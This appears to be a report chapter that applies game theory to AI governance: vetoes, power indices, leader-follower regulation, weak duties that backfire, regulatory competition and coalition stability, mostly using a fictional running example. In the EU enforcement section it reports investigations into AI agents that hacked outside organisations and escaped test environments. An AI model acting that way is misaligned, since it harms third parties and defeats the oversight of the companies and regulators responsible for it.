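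A veto is the power to block something that needs the holder's consent. It cannot bring about a change, so its effect depends on what happens without agreement. If companies needed a licence for each large training run, the licensing agency could impose restraint by refusing licences. In negotiations over a treaty to restrain everyone, a veto has the opposite effect, because companies can keep racing as long as one major state withholds its consent.

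Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the policy institute Chatham House, expect the two leading powers to withhold their consent to a treaty. They argue that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI companies, since it can regulate them at home if it wants to, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. In the running example, a treaty between governments A and B may therefore be out of reach, though each government could still order restraint on its own.

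K binds B1 by denying it chips, which requires no legal authority over B1 and works across borders. But if B1 finds another source, K's choice no longer matters and the six minimal sufficient coalitions become four. Buyers can use the same kind of power by refusing to buy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 Japanese guideline that sets testing requirements for generative AI bought by the government. The requirements bind only companies that want to sell to the government.

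A conditional threat penalizes one of the target's choices but leaves the target free to make it. In the additive game, a developer's payoff is 1.5 higher from racing than from restraint, so it holds back if the penalty it expects for racing is more than 1.5. If it thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than 6. A threat that works takes few resources, because nobody has to carry it out, but the target must believe that somebody would. How a regulator should choose and announce its penalties is a separate game.

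Many commands become threats when a company decides to resist. A company that defies an order may face a fine, which it can treat as a price if it gains more from racing. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build products on. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the maximum fine for developers of these models as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, which it might accept if it thought a lead at the frontier was worth more. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also order a company to correct a problem, and the company cannot avoid that obligation simply by paying.

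### Force in law and force in practice

A rule has legal force if an authorized body has made it binding, and practical force if it changes what people do. It can have either without the other.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were legally binding for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026), but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The rules probably still had some effect in the meantime, because companies knew that fines were coming. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of general-purpose models, describes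 supervision during that year as very cooperative.

Schwab and her co-authors found 39 absolute bans connected with general-purpose AI, 27 of which specify no way to detect a breach. Conditional bans more often specify a detection method, because they usually belong to a regulatory system that already has inspectors.

Guidance that has practical force but no legal force is harder to identify from documents. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, Japan has only guidance and strategy on general-purpose AI, with no binding law. But an expert on Japan told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". An expert on Chile described a consumer agency's recommendation that companies at first resisted and later followed, so chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. In the United Arab Emirates, a central bank guidance note is not formally binding, but a bank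 that ignores it risks losing its licence.

This evidence consists of a few expert accounts, and nobody measured how many companies complied, but it explains why a modeller cannot fill in an effectivity function from legal texts alone. The function should record what a coalition can actually achieve, and a government with a strict law but no inspectors may achieve less than a ministry that only gives advice. K is an extreme case, since no law gives it authority over B1, yet B1 cannot race without K's chips.

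### Measuring power with one number

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to turn a list of sufficient coalitions into one number for each actor. Suppose the six actors join a coalition one at a time, with all 720 orders equally likely. In each order, exactly one actor turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one by joining. An actor's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of orders in which it does so.

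In the order A1, K, government B, government A, A2, B1, the first three to join can restrain A1 and B1 but not A2, so their coalition is insufficient. Adding government A makes it sufficient, so this order counts towards government A's index.

The calculation requires listing the coalitions that each actor can complete. Government A completes a coalition if the earlier members include at least one of government B, K and B1, but not both A1 and A2. Seven combinations of government B, K and B1 meet the first condition, and three combinations of A1 and A2 meet the second (neither developer, A1 alone or A2 alone), which gives 21 coalitions. A1 completes a coalition if A2 has joined, government A has not, and at least one of government B, K and B1 has, which gives seven. Government B completes a coalition if country A is already safe and neither K nor B1 has joined, which gives five.

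Some coalitions come up in more orders than others. If a particular set of s actors joins before a given actor, the other 5 − s join after it, and this can happen in s! × (5 − s)! orders, where s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1. This is 24 orders if one or four actors join before it, and 12 if two or three do. The table counts the coalitions that each actor completes, by the number of earlier members.

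| Actor | 1 earlier member | 2 earlier members | 3 earlier members | 4 earlier members | Orders out of 720 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 312 | 13/30 |
| A1 and A2, each | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 96 | 4/30 |
| Government B, K and B1, each | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 72 | 3/30 |

Government A has 43% of the power, more than three times the 13% that A1 and A2 each have, because it can do alone what the two developers can only do together. K, a private company in a third country, has 10%, the same as government B. The Banzhaf index, the other common measure, counts the coalitions that an actor completes and ignores the order of joining. Of the 50 completions, government A makes 21 (42%), A1 and A2 make seven each (14%), and the others make five each (10%), so the two indices give nearly the same results here.

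The index gives an actor the same score for the power to secure the safe outcome as for the power to spoil it. If an actor completes a sufficient coalition when the actors join in one order, it completes a spoiling coalition when they join in the reverse order. When only the three developers decide, securing the safe outcome takes all three and spoiling it takes only one, but each developer's index is one third in both cases. The index therefore describes how actors share power but not how hard the safe outcome is to reach.

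The index's most serious omission is willingness to act. If each actor independently chooses restraint with probability one half, the chance of a safe outcome is 55%, but if that probability is one in ten, the chance is 3%. The index is the same in both cases because it depends only on what actors could do. It also leaves out what each actor would give up by acting. K and B1 both score 10%, but K would have to turn away a customer, while B1 would have to give up the race.

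When one actor refuses to act, power also shifts to the others. If government A will never order restraint, the other five actors can still secure the safe outcome as long as A1 and A2 both take part. Recalculating the index for those five gives A1 and A2 45% each and the other three about 3% each. A developer with a modest share in the full game therefore has more power than its government had there, but only because the government will not order restraint.

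Willingness can change faster than formal powers. Wilkinson and her co-authors argue that a crisis can weaken vetoes by shortening the time for decisions and making inaction look unacceptable. They cite the Chernobyl disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, which both led to new international rules, and treat the COVID-19 pandemic as a cautionary case because governments' responses were disjointed.

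### Where binding rules exist

The survey by Schwab and her co-authors describes binding rules in 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the European Union. None of the 20 hosted a frontier AI developer. The researchers looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting that were relevant to general-purpose AI, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They found 382 provisions in 101 laws, codes, strategies and similar documents.

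Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are binding. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, though EU law binds two of them, France and Germany. The EU and Brazil together have more than half of the binding provisions, with 26 and 18 respectively. Governments with many documents do not necessarily have much power over developers. The United Kingdom has 12 binding provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on a company that builds general-purpose models.

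The survey found 136 provisions on evaluation, the testing of what AI models can do and how safely they behave. Six are binding, and two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's 2025 framework act on AI. The paper's abstract lists only the EU as having a binding evaluation duty on developers, but its detailed findings also include South Korea's.

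Most bodies that can evaluate AI models cannot act on what they find. Eleven of the jurisdictions have such a body, but only the European AI Office, part of the Commission, can act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some of the world's most advanced models, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it has no legal mandate. An evaluator without enforcement powers cannot guarantee that any developer holds back. It can only inform a government that could. Schwab and her co-authors think the shortest way to binding rules is to attach consequences to the findings of existing evaluators, and that governments can do this without first agreeing internationally on what to prohibit.

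The survey is a working paper. The researchers used a language model to find and classify many of the provisions, then checked each one against the original text. They left out rules on defence and national security, and companies' voluntary commitments. A count of provisions is also a poor measure of how demanding they are. For a model of the AI race, the largest limit is that the survey omits the two countries where companies build nearly all frontier models, and whose governments therefore have the power of command over those companies.

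In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53, a binding law from 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. These duties mainly concern disclosure and do not by themselves make a company slow down. In the running example, a law like this would make it easier for government A or the public to see whether A1 is racing, but it would not add a new sufficient coalition.

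The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Companies could already hold themselves back without it, so the accord does not change what any coalition can guarantee. It may still change what companies expect of one another, which matters in an assurance game.

According to Schwab and her co-authors, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding treaty on AI. They left it out of their count because it covers AI systems in general, not the capabilities of general-purpose models. The eight jurisdictions in the survey that negotiated or signed it took on no duty concerning such models by doing so.

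### The EU's powers since August 2026

The EU is the clearest case of a government with binding power over frontier developers without hosting any. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require its withdrawal.

If the EU joined the running example as a seventh actor, it could guarantee that a particular model was not sold in Europe, but not that the model's developer held back. Its Shapley-Shubik index would be zero, because adding it would never make an insufficient coalition sufficient. Its influence over racing would come from a conditional threat to fine a developer and exclude it from the European market.

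Researchers disagree about how far that threat reaches. Among the work that Schwab and her co-authors review, Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare fuller documentation only for European customers, so European rules need not affect its behaviour elsewhere. Frontier models may be an exception, because the rules could eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice already apply to the model, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much, so companies that sign the code will apply it globally. The code is more detailed than the law but binds only its signatories.

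Mätzler reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models that the Act classifies as carrying systemic risk. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree on the answer.

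The Commission also had trouble finding out what had happened. The Portuguese business news site ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in early November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This fits a weakness that Schwab and colleagues found in every incident-reporting rule they studied. Each rule asks an organisation to report on its own systems, and no body is responsible for combining the reports.

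By early December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to do so that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts some research activities, but Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

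Bloomberg noted that using these powers in formal proceedings could increase the EU's tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The AI Office may also lack the staff to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, which suggests that the groups were not sure of that support.

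## Regulators that move first, alone and in competition

Doubts about enforcement matter because companies try to predict what a regulator will do before they decide how to behave. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a firm that sets its output before its rivals set theirs. One player, the leader, commits to a choice. The other, the follower, sees that choice and picks its best reply. The leader can predict the reply, so it judges each option by how the follower would respond.

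### What a regulator gains by committing

Suppose government A wants to stop A1 from racing in the additive game, where racing is worth 1.5 more to A1 than restraint. The fine for racing is 6, but the government can catch A1 only by inspecting it, which costs 1. Racing does 4 units of harm to the public if nobody catches it and 1 if the government inspects. The table gives the government's payoff.

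| | A1 holds back | A1 races |
|---|---|---|
| Government inspects | −1 | −2 |
| Government does not inspect | 0 | −4 |

If the government and A1 choose at the same time, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. The government has no reason to inspect if A1 always holds back, but A1 races if the government never inspects, which makes inspection worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, the government inspects with probability 1/4, A1 races with probability 1/3, and the government's expected payoff is −1.33.

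Now suppose the government commits in advance to inspect slightly more than one time in four. A1's expected fine is then just over 1.5, so it always holds back, and the government's payoff rises to about −0.25. The government inspects about as often as before, so the whole gain comes from A1 knowing that inspections will continue even if it behaves well. The government has not really committed if it can cut the inspection budget next year, and the commitment is hard to keep because every inspection of a well-behaved company looks like a waste of money.

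Zhang and colleagues apply the leader-follower structure to AI governance. In their model, a company chooses a strategy π for investment, research and deployment, which determines how well its AI does on performance, robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and security, written μ(π). The regulator chooses rules ω to minimise a loss L(μ, ω), which reflects the risks of AI. The company maximises its return J, which depends on μ and on the cost c(μ, ω) of complying. If the regulator leads, it chooses ω to minimise L(μ(π*(ω)), ω), where π*(ω) is the company's best reply to those rules.

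The model assumes that the company picks the reply the regulator prefers when two replies are equally good for the company. In the inspection example, A1 therefore holds back even if the chance of inspection is exactly one in four. Under this assumption, a leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. Zhang and colleagues also allow the regulator to offer rewards as well as penalties. In the example, a reward large enough to make A1 hold back would cost the government at least 1.5, far more than the inspections.

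In the model, the company can also be the leader and the regulator the follower. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for civil uses such as product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and regulators cannot foresee how the technology will develop. They want the regulator to lead in safety-critical and military uses, and for any system above a capability threshold.

This treats leadership as something policymakers can assign, but an actor leads only if it can commit before the other moves. Companies often lead by default because they release products before any rule exists. Suppose that withdrawing an unsafe product in wide use would cause the public 5 units of harm, while leaving it in use would cause 4. A regulator that waits will tolerate the product, and a company that foresees this will release it. A prior rule requiring withdrawal would prevent the release, but only if the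 company believes the regulator would enforce it despite the extra unit of harm.

The larger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues do not specify J or L for any real industry or compute an equilibrium. They left a planned case study of autonomous driving for future work. Their model also has only one company and one regulator, so it cannot show what happens when A1 and A2 obey government A while B1, which A cannot bind, keeps racing.

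### How a weak duty can lower safety

A regulator can commit, enforce its rule perfectly and still make matters worse. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a chain of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game has five steps:

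1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree on how to share the revenue. The developer gets a share δ and the specialist gets the rest.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level s₀, at a cost of c₀s₀².
4. The specialist raises the safety level to s₁, at a cost of c₁(s₁ − s₀)².
5. The product earns rs₁, so a safer product brings in more money.

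The developer's payoff is δrs₁ − c₀s₀², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)rs₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)². If either company walks away, both get 0. The regulator has no payoff in this model.

The specialist moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. Without a rule, the specialist improves the product until another step would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, so it adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁ to whatever it receives. By the same reasoning, the developer invests δr/2c₀. If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies share revenue equally, the developer reaches 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

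Now suppose that the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the rule lets the developer stop investing. Without the rule, a developer that invested nothing would have had a product at 0.25 and lost revenue. With the rule, the specialist has to bring the product to 0.49 alone or give up the business, and it still makes a tiny profit by complying. The developer's payoff rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

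The table applies the model's formulas to several rules, keeping the equal split of revenue.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
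| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. The drop is largest, at a quarter, just above 0.375. Below 0.375, the developer does better by investing as it did before, so the rule has no effect.

In the paper's example, the companies can renegotiate the split once they know the rule, and they choose the one with the highest combined payoff. With a minimum of 0.49, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires whatever the split, as long as each company gets part of the revenue and costs have the quadratic form above.

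Requiring the developer to invest 0.5 and the specialist to invest 1 doubles safety and makes both companies better off. They could not reach this outcome by agreement alone. If the developer kept its promise and invested 0.5, the specialist, which moves last, would add only 0.25 and leave the developer with a payoff of 0.125. The developer foresees this and invests 0.25 instead. The rule works as a commitment device, and both companies would be willing to pay for it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

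If the regulator raises the developer's minimum by ε above its unregulated level and the specialist's by 2ε, each company gains ε/2 − ε² in this example. The gain is largest at ε = 0.25, the case in the last row of the table, and disappears at ε = 0.5. Stricter rules would make the product safer but leave both companies worse off than without regulation. A strict rule on the specialist alone can also bring safety to 1, but the developer then gets the whole gain.

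Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. A minimum again backfired when the regulator set it just below the unregulated level and placed it mainly on the specialist. The combination of 0.5 and 1 again gave the highest total payoff. In the simulations where investing in both qualities at once cost extra, a rule on the specialist alone led the developer to work only on performance and leave safety to the specialist.

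The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If they paid nothing extra for safety, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce investment. The model also has a single developer with no rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider and several competing firms, and its downstream rule does not backfire, since a minimum that the firms would meet anyway changes nothing and a higher one never lowers the provider's investment. In that model, a rule on the provider leads the firms to do less, because the provider's extra work replaces some of their own. Only evidence on how real developers respond to duties on their customers could show which model is closer to reality, and Laufer and colleagues do not offer any.

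If the backfiring result is right, it matters most for countries without a frontier developer. They can most easily regulate the local companies that adapt and deploy foreign models, so they are likely to put the whole duty on these specialists, which is the worst placement. A single small country would probably do little damage, since its rule would barely affect the developer's revenue. The EU avoids that placement because the AI Act also puts duties on the companies that build general-purpose models.

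### Rules that reward openness

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use a similar pair of companies to study rules on openness in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, unless the company makes money from them. This gives developers an incentive to open their models, and its strength depends on how open a model has to be and how much the duties cost.

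In the model, openness ω runs from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully public, with no restrictions on use). The regulator sets a threshold θ, and a developer whose model falls short of it pays a cost p. The developer starts with a model of performance α₀, and the specialist can improve it to α₁. Opening the model costs the developer some of its share δ of the revenue, along with the expense of documenting and releasing it. In return, the developer gains reputation, worth ε per unit of performance, and passes on hosting costs of c per unit to the specialist. Meeting the threshold is better than staying closed if

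p ≥ θ × [(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀].

This condition assumes that the final performance α₁ is the same whether or not the developer opens its model. The right-hand side grows with both the threshold and the quality of the model, so a developer with a strong model will accept a penalty that would lead a developer with a weaker model to open it.

When the model is weak, a rule can help both companies. In one example with α₀ = 0.1 and no rule, the developer keeps the model closed, and the specialist can improve it only to 0.102. The developer's payoff is 0.047 and the specialist's is 0.049. Certain combinations of threshold and penalty raise both payoffs by leading the developer to open the model, which lets the specialist improve it far more. When α₀ = 1, the same kind of rule still raises openness, performance and the specialist's payoff, but it lowers the developer's payoff.

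If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, which leaves both companies worse off. If both the penalty and the threshold are very high, the developer withdraws the model. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend penalties that rise with a model's performance or running costs. A fine based on turnover, like the AI Act's, partly does this.

For frontier models, the most important omission is safety. The analysis assumes that more openness and higher performance are good, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider the risks. Publishing a dangerous model's weights cannot be reversed, so a rule that succeeds in this analysis could still do harm.

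### Users, auditors and the media

These games leave out the people who use AI. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes them in an evolutionary game, where players tend to copy others who are doing better instead of calculating their best reply. The game has three populations: users, who either trust and adopt AI or stay away; developers, who build safe or unsafe systems; and regulators, who either do their job properly or save money by not doing so. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which has language models play the same roles, gives two ways wider adoption could benefit regulators. Taxes on AI sales might fund them, or governments might increase their budgets as more people use AI.

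Alalawi and colleagues find that safe development and user trust require regulators to have a reason to regulate effectively. If they do, and AI is not too risky for users, some trust and some safe development emerge. Regulators also have a reason to be effective when users adopt AI only if they know that regulators are doing a good job, because regulators who do a poor job then lose their benefit. In that case, effective regulation follows as long as it does not cost too much.

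Users can only do this if someone tells them which regulators are effective. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models these informants as a fourth population of journalists and other commentators, who pursue their own interests. A commentator can pay c_I to investigate and always make the right recommendation, or skip the investigation and be wrong with probability p_w. A right recommendation earns a reputational benefit of b_I, and a wrong one brings a loss of c_w. If every user follows the recommendations, investigating is the better choice when c_I is below p_w(b_I + c_w).

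Who disciplines whom depends on what the commentators investigate. The table gives the conditions under which it is stable for developers to build safe systems and for all users to follow the commentators. c_P is the extra cost of a safe system, b_P is what a developer earns from adoption, u is the fine for unsafe development, c_R is the cost of effective regulation and b_R is what a regulator gains from adoption.

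| Commentators investigate | Developers build safe systems if | Regulators regulate effectively if |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | c_P is below b_P | Never |
| Regulators | c_P is below u | c_R is below b_R |

If commentators investigate developers, users avoid unsafe systems, and a developer that cuts corners sells nothing. Regulators then have no one to catch, so they stop spending money on inspections, which Balabanova and colleagues call "soft" regulation. If commentators investigate regulators instead, users adopt AI only where regulation works, and the fine has to deter developers from cutting corners.

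Good information is easiest to sustain when investigating has a low cost. In the main simulations, where p_w is 0.5, if a wrong recommendation has a cost c_w of 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for any positive benefit b_I, while one that costs 5 requires a benefit of more than 9. If only half of users pay attention to commentators, the rewards and losses are halved, so b_I and c_w together must be twice as large for investigating to be worthwhile.

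Investigating is probably less durable than the model suggests. In the model, an uninformed commentator is wrong equally often whether most systems are safe or most are unsafe. In a real market where nearly everything was safe, a lazy reviewer who recommended every product would almost always be right and earn the same reputation as a careful one. Careful reviewers would then disappear until unsafe products became common again, much as government A loses its reason to inspect A1.

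The outcome also depends on the starting point. If unsafe AI harms its users, there is another stable state in which nobody adopts AI, nobody investigates and no developer builds safely, regardless of what commentators can investigate. If unsafe AI still benefits users slightly, they adopt it anyway, and their choices put less pressure on developers.

Regulators' own incentives can lead to a worse outcome. Balabanova and colleagues assume that a regulator earns a reward for catching unsafe developers. If commentators investigate regulators, the fine is smaller than the cost of safety, and unsafe AI still gives users some benefit, developers build unsafe systems and pay the fines, while regulators keep inspecting to earn the reward.

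Private auditors face a similar problem. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) compares ways for a government to pay auditors who check AI companies. Rewarding auditors only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly. If an inspection costs 1 and the reward is 5, careful auditing loses money when fewer than one company in five is unsafe, so auditors stop having a reason to inspect once companies become safe enough. The paper recommends paying auditors by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have found, which requires the government to be able to detect what they missed.

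Users can also check systems themselves. *Trust or Check?* defines trust as checking less often. If checking takes a lot of effort, companies can shift more and more risk onto users. For frontier AI, low-effort checking probably works for everyday faults, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, but much less well for dangers that appear during training, which users never see.

### Local and global games

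When two or more governments set rules, the followers can also choose which leader to follow. Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold (2025) distinguish a "local" game from a "global" one in AI regulation. In the local game, a government and the companies within its reach contend over its rules, and companies may try to capture the regulator, which means getting it to serve their interests. In the global game, governments use rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to help their own countries compete, and companies can engage in regulatory arbitrage by moving activities to where the rules suit them. The two games are connected because a company that can credibly threaten to leave has more influence at home.

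The running example shows when this competition weakens the rules. Suppose K delivers its chips and each government chooses either strict rules, which make its developers hold back, or lax rules, under which they race. A government gains 2.5 for each developer that races in its territory and loses h for each developer that races anywhere. If both governments are lax, A gets 5 − 3h and B gets 2.5 − 3h. If both are strict, each gets 0.

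| Harm h from each racing developer | Developers cannot move | Developers can move freely |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | Both lax, as both prefer | Both lax, as both prefer |
| 0.83 to 1.67 | Both lax, though B would prefer strict rules everywhere | Both lax, though B would prefer strict rules everywhere |
| 1.67 to 2.5 | Both lax, though both would prefer strict rules everywhere | Both lax, though both would prefer strict rules everywhere |
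| Above 2.5 | Both strict | Either both strict or both lax |

A race to the bottom occurs when h is between 1.67 and 2.5. Each government keeps the whole gain from its own developers but shares the harm with the other country, so each chooses lax rules even though both would be better off with strict ones. When h is below 1.67, A does not want a joint agreement, because it has two developers and B has only one. Countries with large AI industries may therefore resist strict rules that countries with smaller industries would welcome.

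Arbitrage matters most when the harm is large. If developers cannot move and h is above 2.5, each government chooses strict rules whatever the other does. If developers can move, a government that is strict alone loses them and suffers the same harm, because they race from the other country. Strict rules are then worthwhile only if the other government also has them, which makes the choice an assurance game.

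Real developers cannot move so easily, because they depend on staff, data centres and electricity, and governments may control chip exports. Moving also lets them escape only some rules. A company can avoid a limit on training by training elsewhere, but a rule on products sold in a country applies wherever the company trained them. Limits on racing mostly concern training, so they are easier to escape this way than most consumer protection rules.

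Capture can change the result even if no company moves. Suppose companies persuade government A to count their gains double. If developers cannot move, A then stays lax until h reaches 5. At h = 3, B would be strict while A1 and A2 raced, and both countries would suffer. Capture can also produce strict rules. A large company may support an expensive licence because smaller rivals cannot afford it. Companies that ask for regulation may therefore want the mutual commitment that Laufer and colleagues describe, or protection from competition. A regulator can get some evidence of their motive by asking whether they would accept duties that cost them more than their rivals.

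Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect governments to face a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, which makes companies follow different rules in each place. Harmonising the rules would reduce both problems, and they think it most likely among groups of countries with similar interests. They also expect the high stakes of AI to push governments towards acting alone.

### When one jurisdiction's rules spread abroad

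A strict rule can sometimes spread between countries without an agreement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, after the EU's seat. In her account, it requires a large market, a regulator with the capacity to enforce strict rules, and a target of regulation that cannot easily move out of reach, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version of a product for each market.

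To illustrate these conditions, suppose a company earns 20 in the EU and 80 elsewhere. Complying with an EU rule costs 3, and making a separate version for the EU costs another 5. A compliant product earns slightly less elsewhere because customers there prefer one without the restrictions.

| Loss of earnings outside the EU | Same product everywhere | Separate EU version | Leave the EU | Cheapest choice |
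|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 20 | Same product everywhere |
| 10% | 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 20 | Separate EU version |

In the first case the rule spreads, and in the second the market fragments. In the second case, the company would leave the EU if complying cost more than 15 instead of 3. A large market therefore makes a company stay, but the cost of a separate version determines whether its other customers also get the protection.

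Christoph and Iradukunda could therefore both be right about the reach of the AI Act, since extra documents for European customers cost little while a second frontier model costs a great deal. A rule that slowed development would be the hardest to spread, because a company that obeyed it everywhere could lose its place at the frontier. The company would have a strong reason to sell an older model in Europe and keep developing newer ones elsewhere.

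By the end of July 2026, few governments had copied the EU's binding duties on general-purpose models. In the survey by Schwab and her co-authors, South Korea was the only other jurisdiction with a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Brazil had the most binding provisions after the EU, but the number of provisions doesn't show whether they reflect European influence or Brazil's own concerns. Jurisdictions have also diverged in how they define open source. Qiu and colleagues note that Singapore's framework expects an open-source model to come with everything needed to retrain it, while the EU focuses on whether the company makes money from it. A bill in the United States mentions open-source models without defining them.

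Evidence on what companies do outside Europe is harder to find. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice may apply the same safety measures worldwide, but it might have adopted them anyway, or because of California's law. To measure the EU's influence, researchers would have to compare how the same company tests and releases models inside and outside Europe, before and after the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic show that it can question American companies about incidents during internal testing as well as products on sale in Europe, but they do not show that either company changed a model as a result.

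An order to correct a model would be a clearer test, because the company would have to choose between changing the model everywhere, keeping a separate version for Europe and withdrawing it from the European market. The Commission had not issued such an order by early December 2026.

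## Which coalitions form and hold together

Rules that apply in only one jurisdiction or to only some companies leave others free to race, so restraining everyone requires several actors to agree. Each must prefer joining the agreement to staying outside it. Whether they do depends on how much the group can gain by acting together, how it divides the gain and what outsiders do.

### Worth and the core

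The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff its members can secure by acting together. If they can pay one another, they can divide that total however they like. Suppose all the actors form one grand coalition N and give actor i a share x_i. The division is in the core if the shares add up to v(N) and the members of every smaller coalition S receive at least v(S) between them. If some coalition received less, its members could leave and divide v(S) so that each was better off.

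In the running example, let a safe outcome be worth 1. A sufficient coalition, which can secure that outcome whatever the others do, is then worth 1, and any other coalition is worth 0. Governments A and B are sufficient together, so a division in the core must give them at least 1. A1, A2 and K are also sufficient together, so it must give them at least 1 too. The two groups share no members and there is only 1 to divide, so the core is empty. In games of this kind, the core is non-empty only if there is a veto player, an actor that belongs to every sufficient coalition, and the example has none.

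An empty core means that, for any agreement, some group can do better by making its own. Suppose governments A and B split the gain equally. K can offer government A 0.6 of the gain to work with K instead, and government B can counter with 0.7. If government A's share reaches 0.9, A1, A2 and government B can all do better by splitting the gain 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 among themselves. The actors may still reach a safe outcome, but the theory cannot predict who will bear the burden of it, and the parties need some other reason to stop renegotiating.

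If government A refuses to order restraint, A1 and A2 become veto players and the core is no longer empty. In the core, A1 and A2 split the whole gain in any proportion. Government B, K and B1 get nothing, because any of them can replace the others.

These calculations treat safety as a sum of money that a coalition's members can keep for themselves. But outsiders also benefit from a safe outcome, and most real coalitions would reduce the danger without eliminating it, because some outsiders would keep racing.

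### What outsiders do

Suppose ten developers play the additive game, in which a developer that races gains 2.5 and harms every developer, including itself, by 1. A coalition of s developers that chooses together counts the harm to all its members, so it compares a member's gain of 2.5 from racing with a total harm of s. A coalition of two would therefore still race, while a coalition of three or more would hold back.

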